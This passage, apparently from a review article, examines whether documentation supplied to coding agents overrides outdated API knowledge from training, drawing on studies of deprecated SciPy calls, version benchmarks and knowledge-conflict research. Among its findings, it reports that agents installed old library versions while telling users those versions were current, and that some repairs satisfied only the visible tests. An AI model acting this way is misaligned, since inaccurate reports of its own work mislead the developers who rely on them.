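# Does current documentation in an agent's context override outdated knowledge from training?

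## Outdated model knowledge and how documentation reaches an agent

A large language model writes text one token, or small piece of text, at a time, using probabilities it computes from the preceding text. Programmers now use these models to write software, and most software depends on libraries, which are packages of ready-made functions that other people maintain and keep changing. A program uses a library through the library's API (application programming interface), which consists of its functions, parameters and conventions. When maintainers change an API, code written for the old version may stop working, and a model trained on that code may keep writing it. Developers try to correct this by giving the model current documentation or their own instructions while it works.

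A change in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, illustrates the problem. SciPy builds on NumPy, a library for arrays of numbers, and for years it also offered NumPy's functions under its own name. For example, `numpy.histogram(data)` and `scipy.histogram(data)` called the same function, which sorts data into bins. In June 2019 the developer Eric Larson proposed ending the duplication. *Deprecation of NumPy functions in SciPy root namespace* (Gommers, 2019) quotes his message and replies to it. SciPy 1.4.0 deprecated the duplicates in December 2019, meaning that they still worked but programmers should stop using them. SciPy 1.12.0 removed them in January 2024, so calling `scipy.histogram` now stops a program with an error. The fix is to call `numpy.histogram` instead.

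### Why a model still writes the old call

Training adjusts a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts its training text well. The knowledge stored in those weights is called parametric knowledge. The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, gives a cutoff of June 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 30 April 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and March 2026 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. All three came out in September or October 2026, so each was about three to seven months out of date at release. The gap then grows until the next release. Vendors rarely update a released model, according to *LLMLagBench* (2025), a study of how to detect cutoffs, partly because training on new data can damage what the model learned before.

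The training data of a model with a cutoff before January 2024 predates the removal of `scipy.histogram`. One example is DeepSeek-Coder, whose data collection ended in February 2023 according to *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 models have training data that extends more than two years past the removal, but they can still produce the old call because that data includes older code that uses it as well as text about the change.

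A single cutoff date overstates how current a model is. *Dated Data* (2024) defines a model's "effective cutoff" for a resource as the date its knowledge of that resource corresponds to, and reports that this date can be far from the cutoff the developer advertises. One cause is that new web crawls include a lot of old material.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured something similar for libraries in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow and asked for a version number beside each imported library. Depending on the model, the median version named had come out 9 to 31 months before the model's training cutoff (about 16 months for GPT-5.4). The choices also clustered on a few popular releases. Version 1.24.3, for example, made up 43 per cent of NumPy annotations. The researchers'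 explanation is that a release several years old has had time to spread through documentation and dependency files, while one from just before the cutoff has barely appeared anywhere.

That explanation is plausible, but the range is less certain than it looks. The models at both ends, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, have no published cutoff, so the researchers asked the models for the date. *LLMLagBench* found that models can get this date wrong. Three quarters of the tasks also date from 2020 to 2022, which may have skewed the answers towards older releases. The GPT-5.4 figure does not depend on a self-reported cutoff.

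Old examples need not outnumber new ones for the old call to persist. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 pairs of a deprecated API and its replacement from eight Python libraries, then searched public code for functions that used either one. They found 9,022 functions with an old API and 19,103 with a new one. From each function they cut the line containing the call and everything after it, and had seven models write the next line without any documentation. Their measure was:

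deprecated usage rate = completions with the old API ÷ (completions with the old API + completions with the new API)

Of the completions that used either an outdated API or its replacement, 25 to 38 per cent used the outdated one, even though current code was twice as common as outdated code in the sample. Only 9 to 23 per cent of all completions used either API. The models tested were older ones, GPT-3.5 and six open code models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, so the results don't show how often a 2026 agent makes the same mistake.

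The code around the gap affected how often the models used deprecated APIs far more than the choice of model did. The models used the deprecated API in 70 to 90 per cent of the counted completions when the unfinished function came from outdated code, and in 9 to 18 per cent when it came from up-to-date code. The overall rate therefore depends on the proportion of each kind of prompt in the sample. With equal numbers of both, GPT-3.5's rate would have been about 49 per cent instead of 37.

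The models also did worse where old and new usage looked alike. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, moved many functions without otherwise changing them, such as `torch.lstsq`, which became `torch.linalg.lstsq`. Deprecated usage was roughly 50 to 70 per cent for PyTorch, compared with around 20 per cent or lower for NumPy and scikit-learn. The histogram change resembles the PyTorch one, since only the prefix differs and little in the surrounding code indicates which prefix is right.

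### Agents, harnesses and the context

A model on its own only produces text. A coding agent is a model in a loop with tools that read files, edit them and execute commands. The software that runs this loop is part of the harness, which *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, defines as everything in an agent except the model. A harness can be very small. For example, Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system, has about 100 lines of Python and one tool, a command line.

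In each round of the loop the harness assembles some text and sends it to the model. The model's output may request an action, such as opening a file. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. All the text that the model receives for its next output is its context, and this includes instructions, the conversation so far, files and command results. What the model computes can be written as

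P(next token | context; weights)

Loading documentation into the context does not change the model's weights. If a developer explains the histogram change on Monday and opens a new session on Tuesday, the model has the same parametric knowledge as before the explanation. Anthropic states in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that every session begins with a fresh context. Claude Code has a memory feature, but it also consists of written notes, which the harness loads into the context at the start of each session. A lasting correction requires retraining the model or editing its weights, as Lin and colleagues tried to do for deprecated APIs.

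Current information can enter the context by several routes, the most direct being the user's message. In a given session, a developer can tell the agent that `scipy.histogram` no longer exists and that it should use `numpy.histogram`.

An instruction file saves the retyping. The harness loads this project file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session. But Claude Code loads an instruction file in a subfolder only once the agent works with a file there. Anthropic describes the contents as "context, not enforced configuration." The model receives a line about NumPy, for example, but the harness does not block code that ignores it.

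A skill is a packaged set of instructions and documents that the agent may open when it judges them relevant. Nine of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined support skills in a common format. A skill on migrating SciPy code could hold far more detail than an instruction file, but the model has to recognise that it needs the skill when asked for a bar chart of measurements.

The agent can also fetch passages from a documentation server. Eight of the eleven systems support the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, which can be used for this. The agent must decide when to search the documentation, and little prompts a lookup when the model treats `scipy.histogram` as working code.

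Lastly, the agent can read the installed package, which is the code that will run. In SciPy 1.9, which still had the deprecated functions, the package's start-up file contains the text of a warning and a comment marking the NumPy names as deprecated. An agent may miss these because none of the eleven agents searches code by meaning; they rely on tools such as exact text search and file-name patterns. The warning is a template with a blank where the function's name goes, so a search for "scipy.histogram" would miss it.

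### Removed, modified and added APIs

What the documentation has to do depends on the kind of change. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 270 API updates, distinguishes deprecation (which it defines to include removal), modification and addition. Its sample update notice is for the histogram change.

When maintainers deprecate or remove an API, the documentation contradicts something the model learned, and the model has to replace a familiar call with a different one. An agent that runs the program will see an error if the API has been removed, but a deprecated API can still work. For example, `scipy.histogram` was deprecated in version 1.4.0 but still returned the right answer until it was removed, so an agent that checked only whether its code ran would have had no reason to change it.

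When maintainers modify an API, they keep the function but change its name, parameters or return type, so the model's knowledge is partly right. For example, SciPy 1.12.0 replaced one tolerance argument of its iterative equation solvers with `rtol` and announced that the default of another argument, `atol`, would change to zero in 1.14. Using the wrong argument name can prevent the call from running. The default affects when the solver stops iterating, so a program that relies on the old value can run without an error but behave differently.

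A model has no outdated knowledge of an API added after its training, so documentation has nothing to override. The same release introduced `scipy.optimize.isotonic_regression`, which fits a curve that never changes direction. A model trained earlier doesn't know the function or its parameters, so it may write the method out by hand or use another library. That code can be correct, in which case no error will show that a shorter solution existed. If the model tries the new function without documentation, it has to guess how to call it.

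### What "override" requires

Documentation overrides outdated knowledge only if five conditions hold. The text must reach the model, the model must follow it over what it learned in training, the resulting code must apply it correctly, the effect must last through the session, and the text must be true. Experiments often test only some of these. Ashik and colleagues, for example, placed the update notice directly in the prompt, so their results don't show whether an agent would have found it.

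Whether documentation reaches the model depends on the routes above. For example, a correct note about `numpy.histogram` has no effect if it is in a skill that the agent never opens.

Once the note is in the context, it may contradict the model's parametric knowledge, which is called a knowledge conflict. The context can also contradict itself. If an agent reads the files of an old project and they call `scipy.histogram` in twenty places, the single line of documentation has to outweigh those twenty examples as well as the training data. The completion tests by Wang and colleagues suggest how strongly such examples can influence a model, at least for older models with no documentation in the context.

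The histogram change is easy to apply correctly, since the agent only has to import NumPy and change a prefix. The solver change is harder, because a model might read the notice and adopt `rtol` but overlook the new default for `atol`, and so produce code that stops the calculation at the wrong point.

The effect also has to last. An agent may write a histogram correctly in its first file, then write another hours later, after its context has filled with source code, test results and error messages. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a context limit of one million tokens for each current Claude model, so the note may well still be in context, but that doesn't guarantee it still influences the output.

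Finally, the documentation has to be accurate, and even official documentation can be wrong. SciPy's developers wrote in the 1.4.0 release notes that SciPy's duplicates of NumPy functions would stay available until 2.0.0, but they removed the functions in 1.12.0. If a developer had copied the original notice into an instruction file, the agent would have had good advice about which function to use, but it would also have been told that existing calls were safe until 2.0.0. Loading the 1.12.0 notes on the day of its release would not have corrected the error, because SciPy's developers didn't record the removal until the notes for 1.13.0.

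## Giving the agent only a version number

Developers often give an agent a version number but no documentation. A Python project usually lists its dependencies in a file, with lines such as `scipy==1.12.0`, and a user may write "use SciPy 1.12" in the prompt. Either one identifies the API that the code must fit but doesn't describe it. The version number helps only if the model learned in training which functions belong to which version, so that "1.12" makes `numpy.histogram` more likely and `scipy.histogram` less likely. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the training text mixes code from many releases, and much of that code has no version label.

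### Code for versions in the training data

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) uses 328 Python problems to test whether models can write code for the library version they are told to use. The researchers searched the change logs of 26 libraries for changes that break existing code, and wrote a task, starter code and a reference solution for each change. The prompt names the exact version, and the answer runs in an environment with that version installed. An answer counts as correct only if it passes hidden tests.

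One problem is to draw a violin plot with version 0.13.0 of seaborn, a charting library. GPT-4o-mini's solution failed. It set the smoothing with the argument `bw`, which seaborn had deprecated in favour of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

The researchers chose library versions from 2014 to 2023 so that they would fall within most of the models' training data. The problems therefore mainly test whether a model can pick out the right version from several it has seen. The strongest models solved about half the problems with one attempt and no outside help. OpenAI's o1 scored 51.2 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 50.0, GPT-4o 49.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 48.8 and GPT-4.1 48.5. Each score has a standard error of 2.8 points, so these models are effectively tied. Newly added features were the hardest kind of change, and models solved 25 to 50 per cent of those problems.

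Retrieval helped somewhat. The researchers built a database of 536 documentation pages, searched it for each problem and put the three best matches in the prompt. GPT-4.1's score rose from 48.5 to 58.5 per cent, and Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest score with retrieval, 59.4 per cent. But the search found only about half of the relevant pages on average, so these scores don't measure how well a model does when it has the right page.

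Letting the models try again after an error helped more. When an answer failed, the researchers ran a short visible test and returned the error to the model, which raised GPT-4.1's score to 63.4 per cent and GPT-4.1-mini's from 44.2 to 68.0. Some of the gain may have come from the wording of the errors. In the seaborn problem, the error message named both replacement arguments, as documentation would. Some repairs also satisfied only the visible test. After debugging, GPT-4.1 passed 76.8 per cent of the visible tests, 13 points above its score on the hidden tests.

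Web access alone made little difference to scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 44 to 47 per cent as an agent with a search tool but no way to run code, compared with 45 per cent without any tools. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with internet and terminal access, scored 48.8 per cent, the same as the model alone.

One failure shows how a search can go wrong. The task was to compute a Bessel function, I₀(x), in PyTorch 1.10, using PyTorch's own special functions if that version had them and another library if not. The answer was a single call, `torch.special.i0`. Zencoder, a coding assistant, searched the web several times, found no page confirming that the function existed in 1.10, and wrote the mathematics out by hand. For large inputs it used the approximation

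I₀(x) ≈ eˣ / √(2πx)

This is about 0.6 per cent too low at x = 20, and the test allowed an error of one part in 100,000. SciPy has the same function and the task allowed SciPy, so the assistant could have passed without finding out whether PyTorch 1.10 has it. Web pages often describe a function without saying which releases contain it, but checking an installed copy of PyTorch 1.10 would have settled the question.

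Existing code may be a better guide than a version number. In *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of package versions and asked them either to write a program from scratch or to adapt one that worked with different versions. Every model did better at adapting, partly because much of a working program needs no change. The models were old, and GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3 were among the strongest.

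The published GitChameleon 2.0 results also cover models only up to mid-2025. Every prompt named the version, so the results don't show how much the version number itself contributed to the scores.

### With and without the version number

Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, made that comparison on newer models. They first had to establish what each release contained. For 29 releases of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, they took the index that maintainers publish with the online documentation, then installed the release and had a program list its functions and their parameters. They needed both sources because documentation has gaps. PyTorch's index omitted `torch.Size` until version 2.4, for example, although the class dates from the library's earliest releases. The researchers then filled in a table:

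A[API, version] = 1 if both sources contain the API, 0 if it is absent, NA if the sources conflict

The researchers counted an API as absent once maintainers dropped it from the documentation, even if it stayed in the code. They tracked each API's parameters in a second table. They call an API stable if it has the same parameters in every release covered, and evolving if maintainers added, removed or changed it between those releases.

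The benchmark has three tasks:

- **Calling:** the model fills in a missing call in a file from a public project that pins the library to a known release.
- **Identification:** the model names a function from a description with the name blanked out.
- **Signature recall:** the model writes out a function's parameters from memory.

The calling task isolates the effect of the version number by adding information in stages. The model first sees only the code, then the code with a description of the needed function that omits its name, and finally both with a line such as `# requires: torch==2.2`. The description raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and the version line added almost nothing. On evolving PyTorch APIs, accuracy with the version line went from 89.0 to 90.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and from 77.2 to 77.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

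The description that produced the first gain only told the model which function the programmer wanted. Cipollone and colleagues present this gain as a benefit of documentation, but they had removed phrases that revealed versions, so the description didn't document what had changed.

They also conclude that current models are largely "version-oblivious". The calling task is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the models made few version errors for the version line to correct. Even for evolving APIs, only about 1 per cent of answers from the GPT, Claude and Gemini models named a function from the wrong release. Most wrong answers named either a different function from the target release or one that had never existed. The researchers reply that models fall back on common functions that work in most versions, which hides their ignorance of the rest. This is plausible, and it would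 also explain why such code often runs.

Version mix-ups are more common at the level of parameters. When GPT-5.5 recalled the signatures of functions that had changed, 6.3 per cent of the PyTorch parameters it listed belonged to a different release, and another 6.5 per cent had never appeared in any release covered. For SciPy the figures were 4.5 and 16.2 per cent, so the model invented parameters more often than it confused versions. The prompts always named the version, so this task can't show whether the model would have done worse without it.

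Scores on stable APIs were about the same for every release, but scores on evolving APIs fell as releases got newer. This happened even for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, whose cutoffs came after every release in the benchmark. The researchers think this is because less code for newer releases had accumulated by the time of training. That fits the earlier finding that models tend to write version numbers from well before their cutoff. Giving a model the version number of a recent release can't compensate for this, because the model has seen little code for that release even if it recognises the number.

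In the main runs, models answered without reasoning first. Turning reasoning on for PyTorch raised scores but left most of the gap between stable and evolving APIs. For Sonnet 4.6, that gap grew from 4.7 points at the oldest release to 10.9 at the newest with reasoning, and from 5.6 to 11.5 without it. The researchers also gave Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for 16,444 prompts that named the PyTorch version, and it never used the tool. The instructions to output only the missing code may have discouraged searching, and an agent in a real project has more freedom to search.

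### Errors towards newer versions

Outdated code is the familiar problem, but a model can also write code that is too new for the project. Rasyidi and Faiz (2026), in *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*, looked for errors in both directions using Qiskit, a Python library for programming quantum computers. They picked versions 0.43 (April 2023), 1.3 (November 2024) and 2.0 (March 2025), between which the API changed substantially. Each of 50 tasks began with a phrase such as "Using Qiskit v1.3". Seventeen models wrote three answers per task and version, and the researchers ran every answer in all three versions. The result for each model is a grid:

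D[s][t] = share of answers requested for version s that pass when run on version t

GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, wrote code that passed on the requested Qiskit version in 67.3% of its answers for v0.43, 25.3% for v1.3 and 82.0% for v2.0. Of the answers it wrote for v1.3, 69.3% passed when run on v2.0. With 150 answers per version, at least 66 failed on the version the prompt named but passed on a later one. Outdated code would normally pass on the earlier version and fail on the later one, because maintainers remove old functions over time. Rasyidi and Faiz conclude that the agent often wrote newer Qiskit idioms than the prompt asked for.

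The scoring probably exaggerates this. An answer that ran correctly but triggered a deprecation warning did not count as a pass, and such warnings made up 303 of this agent's 630 failures. Of the answers it wrote for v0.43, about 66% passed on v2.0 but only 29% on v1.3, according to the study's summary figures. Newer idioms can't easily explain why code written for the oldest version passes more often on the newest version than on one in between. Version 1.3 may have produced warnings for a lot of code that worked. On the other hand, the tests were lenient about correctness, checking that the code ran and returned something suitable but not that the quantum circuit was right.

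GitChameleon 2.0 contains a clearer example. GPT-4.5 had to compute the exponential of each matrix in a stack, using SciPy 1.8.1. It called `scipy.linalg.expm` on the whole stack, explaining that SciPy should handle this. The program stopped with an error because the function accepts only one matrix at a time in that version. SciPy 1.9.0 added support for stacks. After seeing the error, the model processed the matrices one by one and passed.

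Both kinds of error arise when the version number has little influence, because the model then writes whichever usage the rest of the prompt makes most likely. That may be an old call with years of examples in the training data or a newer one that has since become standard. LibEvoBench counts parameters from earlier and later releases together, so how often each error happens is unclear. The difference matters for projects that have to stay on an old release, where an instruction to use the latest API would make the problem worse.

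### When the agent chooses the version

Sometimes the agent has to supply the version number itself. Koniukhova (2026), in *Coding Agents Keep Installing the Old Version of Your Library*, gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini everyday tasks such as adding "the current" version of a library to a small project. The test used 20 libraries that had changed in 2026. For the 11 where the agent could end up on the wrong version, it ended up on the current one in 32 of 66 runs. The agents always did so with the video player Video.js and never with Hedera or LadybugDB. When they ended up on an old version, usually the code still worked and the agent told the user that the version was current.

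These cases were deliberately difficult, so the 48 per cent success rate is not an estimate for libraries in general. For some of the libraries, the package registry still labelled the old package as the latest, or the user's request used an old name. For the other nine, an ordinary install command fetched the new version.

*YUL* (2026), which presents a tool for blocking outdated dependencies, reports that agents declared an outdated version in 29 per cent of runs with Claude Opus and 39 per cent with DeepSeek. It attributes this to models recalling old version numbers from training.

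An old version can be a security risk. Wang and colleagues, who measured how far models' version numbers lag behind, give the example of a model that requested `cryptography==41.0.3`, a release that installs without trouble but has seven publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. The mistake is also hard to notice, because if the agent then writes old code to match the old release, the program runs. The agent could avoid many of these errors by looking up the newest release in the package registry instead of relying on memory, although this fails when the registry's own label for the newest release is out of date.

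### Releases after the training cutoff

A version number in the context can make a model more likely to write certain code only if the model learned in training to associate that number with particular ways of using the library. A model trained before a release has had little or no chance to learn those associations. For example, `isotonic_regression` was new in SciPy 1.12.0, and a model trained before that release can't learn about the function from the version number alone.

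The Qiskit results mostly fit this. The three models with cutoffs before v1.3's release all did worse on v2.0 than on v0.43. Llama 3.3, for example, scored 0.353 on v0.43 and 0.127 on v2.0. Of the nine models with cutoffs in March 2025 or later, eight did better on v2.0. Comparing each model with itself avoids confusing an early cutoff with a weak model. In LibEvoBench, for models whose cutoffs fell within the range of releases, scores on evolving APIs dropped by 4.8 points over the releases before the cutoff and by a further 8.3 after it.

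A model can write working code for a release it has never seen, because most of a library usually stays the same. Gemma 4 31B, whose training cutoff was two months before Qiskit 2.0 was released, scored 0.473 on that version and 0.427 on v0.43. Version 2.0 removed many functions that Qiskit's developers had deprecated during the 1.x series, so Gemma's training data could have included text about their replacements.

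Information about anything new has to come from outside the model. Rasyidi and Faiz took answers that had passed on the requested version but failed on a newer one, and gave each model its code, the error message and notes on what had changed. Gemma 4 then repaired all 22 of its answers for v2.0, and Llama 3.3 repaired 15 of 31. Because the models also saw the error message, we can't tell how much the notes alone helped.

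No study here covers GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5 by name. The newest models in the two controlled tests, LibEvoBench and the Qiskit study, are GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and Claude Opus 4.7. Later models' training data probably covers more library releases, but it still has a cutoff date.

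## How a model weighs supplied text against what it learned in training

Researchers have mostly used factual questions, such as who directed a film, to study knowledge conflicts, because short answers are easy to score. Their early results contradicted each other. Researchers later traced much of the disagreement to differences in experimental setup, and some of those differences also arise when a coding agent reads documentation.

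### Defining a knowledge conflict

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, give a definition that covers both questions and code. The researcher first gives a model M a query q with no other information, and treats the answer as the model's parametric knowledge:

y = M(q)

The researcher then writes a context c′ that contradicts this answer and runs the model again with both:

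y′ = M(c′, q)

Pairing the context c′ with the question q creates a knowledge conflict. The model's new response y′ counts as parametric if it matches the original answer, conflicting if it follows the context, and other if it does neither.

Suppose a developer asks a model for code that sorts measurements into bins, and the model answers with `scipy.histogram`. The developer then asks again, with a notice in the context to use `numpy.histogram` instead. The new answer counts as "parametric" if it still uses `scipy.histogram`, and as "other" if it uses a hand-written loop. An answer with `numpy.histogram` counts as "conflicting", even though it is what the developer wants.

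These labels record where an answer came from, not whether it is correct. Most experiments use invented statements as the context because the model can't have learned them in training. A model is right to keep its original answer if the context lists London as the capital of France, but wrong to keep it if SciPy really has removed the function. The same rate of parametric answers can therefore reflect either good judgement or a failure to update.

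### Why the early studies disagreed

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and swapped the answer for another name. One passage stated that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. The researchers changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", and the model still answered that the United States had fought Germany. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and measured

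memorisation ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

A model trained on questions about news articles gave the original answer up to 75 per cent of the time. This share rose with model size. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, it went from under 15 per cent for a model of 60 million parameters to at least 50 per cent for one of 11 billion.

These were versions of T5, an older model, trained specifically to answer questions, in some cases the same questions later used to test them. How far a model follows its context depends partly on how developers train it. Models trained with less relevant passages relied more on memory, and adding altered passages to the training data cut the ratio on the training questions from 29.5 to 2.6 per cent.

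Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the altered passages were part of the problem. Swapping one name leaves the rest of the passage pointing to the original answer. In one example, the altered text gives London as the capital of the USA, but the same sentence still mentions the Washington Monument.

They asked eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, for answers with supporting explanations. ChatGPT then wrote a new passage supporting a different answer. The researchers discarded cases where a passage didn't support its answer, or where a model changed its answer after reading its own explanation. The models then chose one of the two answers or "uncertain".

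With the new passage as the only evidence, ChatGPT's memorisation ratio was 3.7 per cent on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works. This means it followed the passage about 96 per cent of the time, a figure that later papers often quote. The other models' ratios on PopQA ranged from 1.7 to 15.8 per cent. On a second set of questions, which required several steps of reasoning, one small model had a ratio of 44.9 per cent. The models kept their original answers much more often when given word-swapped passages, so the coherence of the text mattered.

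The ratio rose when the context also contained a passage supporting the original answer. With one passage on each side, it reached 43.0 per cent for ChatGPT and increased from 8.9 to 65.4 per cent for GPT-4. Even with two passages against the original answer and one for it, GPT-4 kept that answer about half the time.

The length of the passage also mattered. When the researchers replaced the contradicting passage with a bare statement of its answer, ChatGPT chose that answer in 18.8 per cent of cases, down from 56.7 per cent. Shortening the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference. A one-line correction in a project full of old calls resembles that bare statement. However, the researchers used models from 2023 and didn't test code.

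### One source, competing sources and explicit instructions

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that researchers had been comparing results from three different situations, or regimes:

- **Single-source updating:** the context contains one document and nothing that brings the model's trained answer into play. The quality of the document matters most.
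- **Competitive integration:** the trained answer is also in the context, for example because the model gave it earlier in the conversation. The strength of the model's knowledge matters most.
- **Task-appropriate selection:** the instructions specify which source to use, and the model's response depends mainly on them.

Jeripity Venkata tested this on five recent models with 450 PopQA questions, each paired with a sentence stating a false answer. For single-source updating, the false sentence came just before the question. For competitive integration, the prompt gave the question, the model's earlier answer, the words "New source disagrees", the false sentence and then the question again. For task-appropriate selection, 100 of the questions came with an instruction to use either only the document or only the model's own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with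 the false sentence.

| Model | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use the document | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |

Jeripity Venkata used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a model had met a fact in training. When the false sentence appeared alone, popularity made little difference except for Llama. It mattered more once the model had already answered. Claude then followed the false sentence for 95.3 per cent of obscure facts and 71.7 per cent of well-known ones. A statistical model of these responses had the form

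log-odds of following the context = a + β × log(page views + 1)

β was between −0.38 and −0.50 for the five models. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm therefore multiplied the odds of following the context by e^β, or about 0.60 to 0.69. The effect was weakest for Gemini and disappeared in some of the checks.

The paper's discussion section mistakenly overstates GPT-5.5's compliance. It gives 94.6 per cent as the model's rate for well-known facts after an earlier answer, but the results list that figure for obscure facts and 71.0 per cent for well-known ones.

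The framework reconciles most of the earlier findings. Longpre and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both tested single documents, but the documents differed in coherence. When Xie and colleagues added a passage supporting the trained answer, it competed with the first document, and the models returned to their trained answers. The evidence on coherence comes from Xie and colleagues, because Jeripity Venkata didn't vary it. Training and model size also differed between the two older studies, so coherence may not fully explain why their results differed. Jeripity Venkata reports that the seven models tested in earlier work ignored documents 47 per cent of the time, but Longpre and colleagues give no such figure.

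The competition test also has a weakness. In another version, a single message stated GPT-5.5's earlier answer, and the model still followed the false sentence 98.2 per cent of the time. The rate dropped to 84.0 per cent only when the earlier answer appeared as the model's own turn. Jeripity Venkata attributes this drop to the conversation structure, but only that version included the words "New source disagrees", which may have made the model more cautious.

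If the findings carry over to code, the timing of a correction could matter. An agent that reads the histogram notice before writing anything is close to the single-source case if the project contains no old calls, but one that has just written `scipy.histogram` has its own earlier answer in the context. The popularity effect also suggests that widely used APIs would be hardest to correct, because the model has seen so many examples of the old usage.

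Popularity may not work the same way for APIs, because they change, whereas the PopQA questions are mostly about stable facts, such as the author of a book. According to Jeripity Venkata, Marjanović and colleagues found in 2024 that whether a fact changes over time predicts a model's response to contradicting text better than the fact's popularity does.

Text can also displace an answer learned in training without contradicting it. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one irrelevant passage with each question. ChatGPT then gave its original answer only 9.8 per cent of the time and chose "uncertain" 72.0 per cent of the time, although it had answered all these questions consistently before. The researchers had told it to answer from the evidence, so "uncertain" was often a reasonable choice. Even so, unrelated documentation in the context may not be harmless.

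### How the task changes the outcome

When a question has one short answer, it is easy to specify which source to use. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested the same facts in different tasks. They identified facts on which a model gave consistent answers, then prepared passages that agreed with the answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For a question about what caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity caused them, and an implausible one is that a dance party did.

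The models used these passages in five tasks:

- copying the sentence that answers the question
- answering from the passage alone
- answering from the model's own knowledge and disregarding the passage
- giving both the passage's answer and the model's own
- answering from two passages that disagree

Contradictions had little effect on copying but lowered performance on the tasks that required knowledge. GPT-5.2, told to rely on its own knowledge, scored 89.2 per cent when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8 per cent when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7 per cent when the contradiction was plausible. The failure therefore depended on how believable the false text was, as well as on the conflict itself.

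Instructions to use only the passage did not always work either. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that matched its own answer. This seems to contradict Jeripity Venkata's finding that every model followed the document when told to, possibly because the material differed. Jeripity Venkata supplied one sentence that stated the answer, while Sun and colleagues supplied passages that could require interpretation, with several possible answers to choose from.

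Writing code from a migration notice doesn't closely match any of the five tasks. The notice should determine which function the model calls, but the model needs its training for the language's syntax, the algorithm and everything else the notice leaves out. It couldn't literally follow an instruction to use only the supplied text, and telling it to rely on general programming knowledge could favour the old call. An instruction to treat the documentation as authoritative only for the library in question is probably safer, though neither study tested this.

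### Wording, explanation and repetition

A claim's phrasing also affects whether a model follows it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) phrased 3,462 false facts in 19 ways each, producing 65,778 statements, including plain assertions, commands, rumours, questions, hedged claims and appeals to an authority. After each statement, a model answered two yes-or-no questions, one about the true fact and one about the false replacement. A response counted as following the context only if the model rejected the true fact and accepted the false one. They used two questions because models may favour "no" regardless of the content.

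They analysed 16 models and ranked the phrasings by how often models followed them. These ranked significantly higher than chance would predict:

- commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France"
- formal language
- appeals to an authority
- suppositions
- emotional appeals
- sentences phrased as if for a child

Counterfactuals, questions, weakly worded claims and reports of someone else's belief ranked significantly lower. This suggests writing "Use `numpy.histogram`" in a project note rather than "I think `scipy.histogram` might be gone". The advice is tentative because the models had 1 billion to 30 billion parameters and every statement was false. The ranking also doesn't show how much this wording would help a current coding agent.

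Attributing a false statement to an authority can make a model less likely to follow it. Bae and colleagues gave models false statements about capital cities, some in the form of an announcement by the country's president. Llama 3 1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, followed 47.7 per cent of the plain statements but only 16.8 per cent of the announcements. Perhaps a presidential announcement of a new capital resembles a news story, which a reader might reasonably doubt. Du and colleagues instead used phrasings that cited reference works and similar sources for a fact.

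Forceful instructions don't reliably help either. Sun and colleagues compared weak, neutral and strong instructions on two small models. In the strong version, they told the model that it "MUST strictly and exclusively use" a source. Mistral-7B's average score rose slightly, from 46.5 per cent with the neutral wording to 49.5 with the strong wording, but OLMo2-7B's fell from 44.5 to 30.8.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether a passage that contradicts a model's training has more influence when it gives reasons. When they added an explanation to plausible passages, Qwen2.5-14B's score on questions about the passage rose from 70.2 to 85.5 per cent. Its score when it was supposed to ignore the passage fell from 25.7 to 4.1 per cent, so the explanation increased reliance on the text whether or not that was appropriate. Because explanations also made the passages longer, the researchers tested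 the effect of length separately by repeating the original passage until it was about as long as the explained version. Repetition worked about as well as explanation on questions about the passage and interfered less when the model was supposed to use its own knowledge.

### How the two sources combine inside the model

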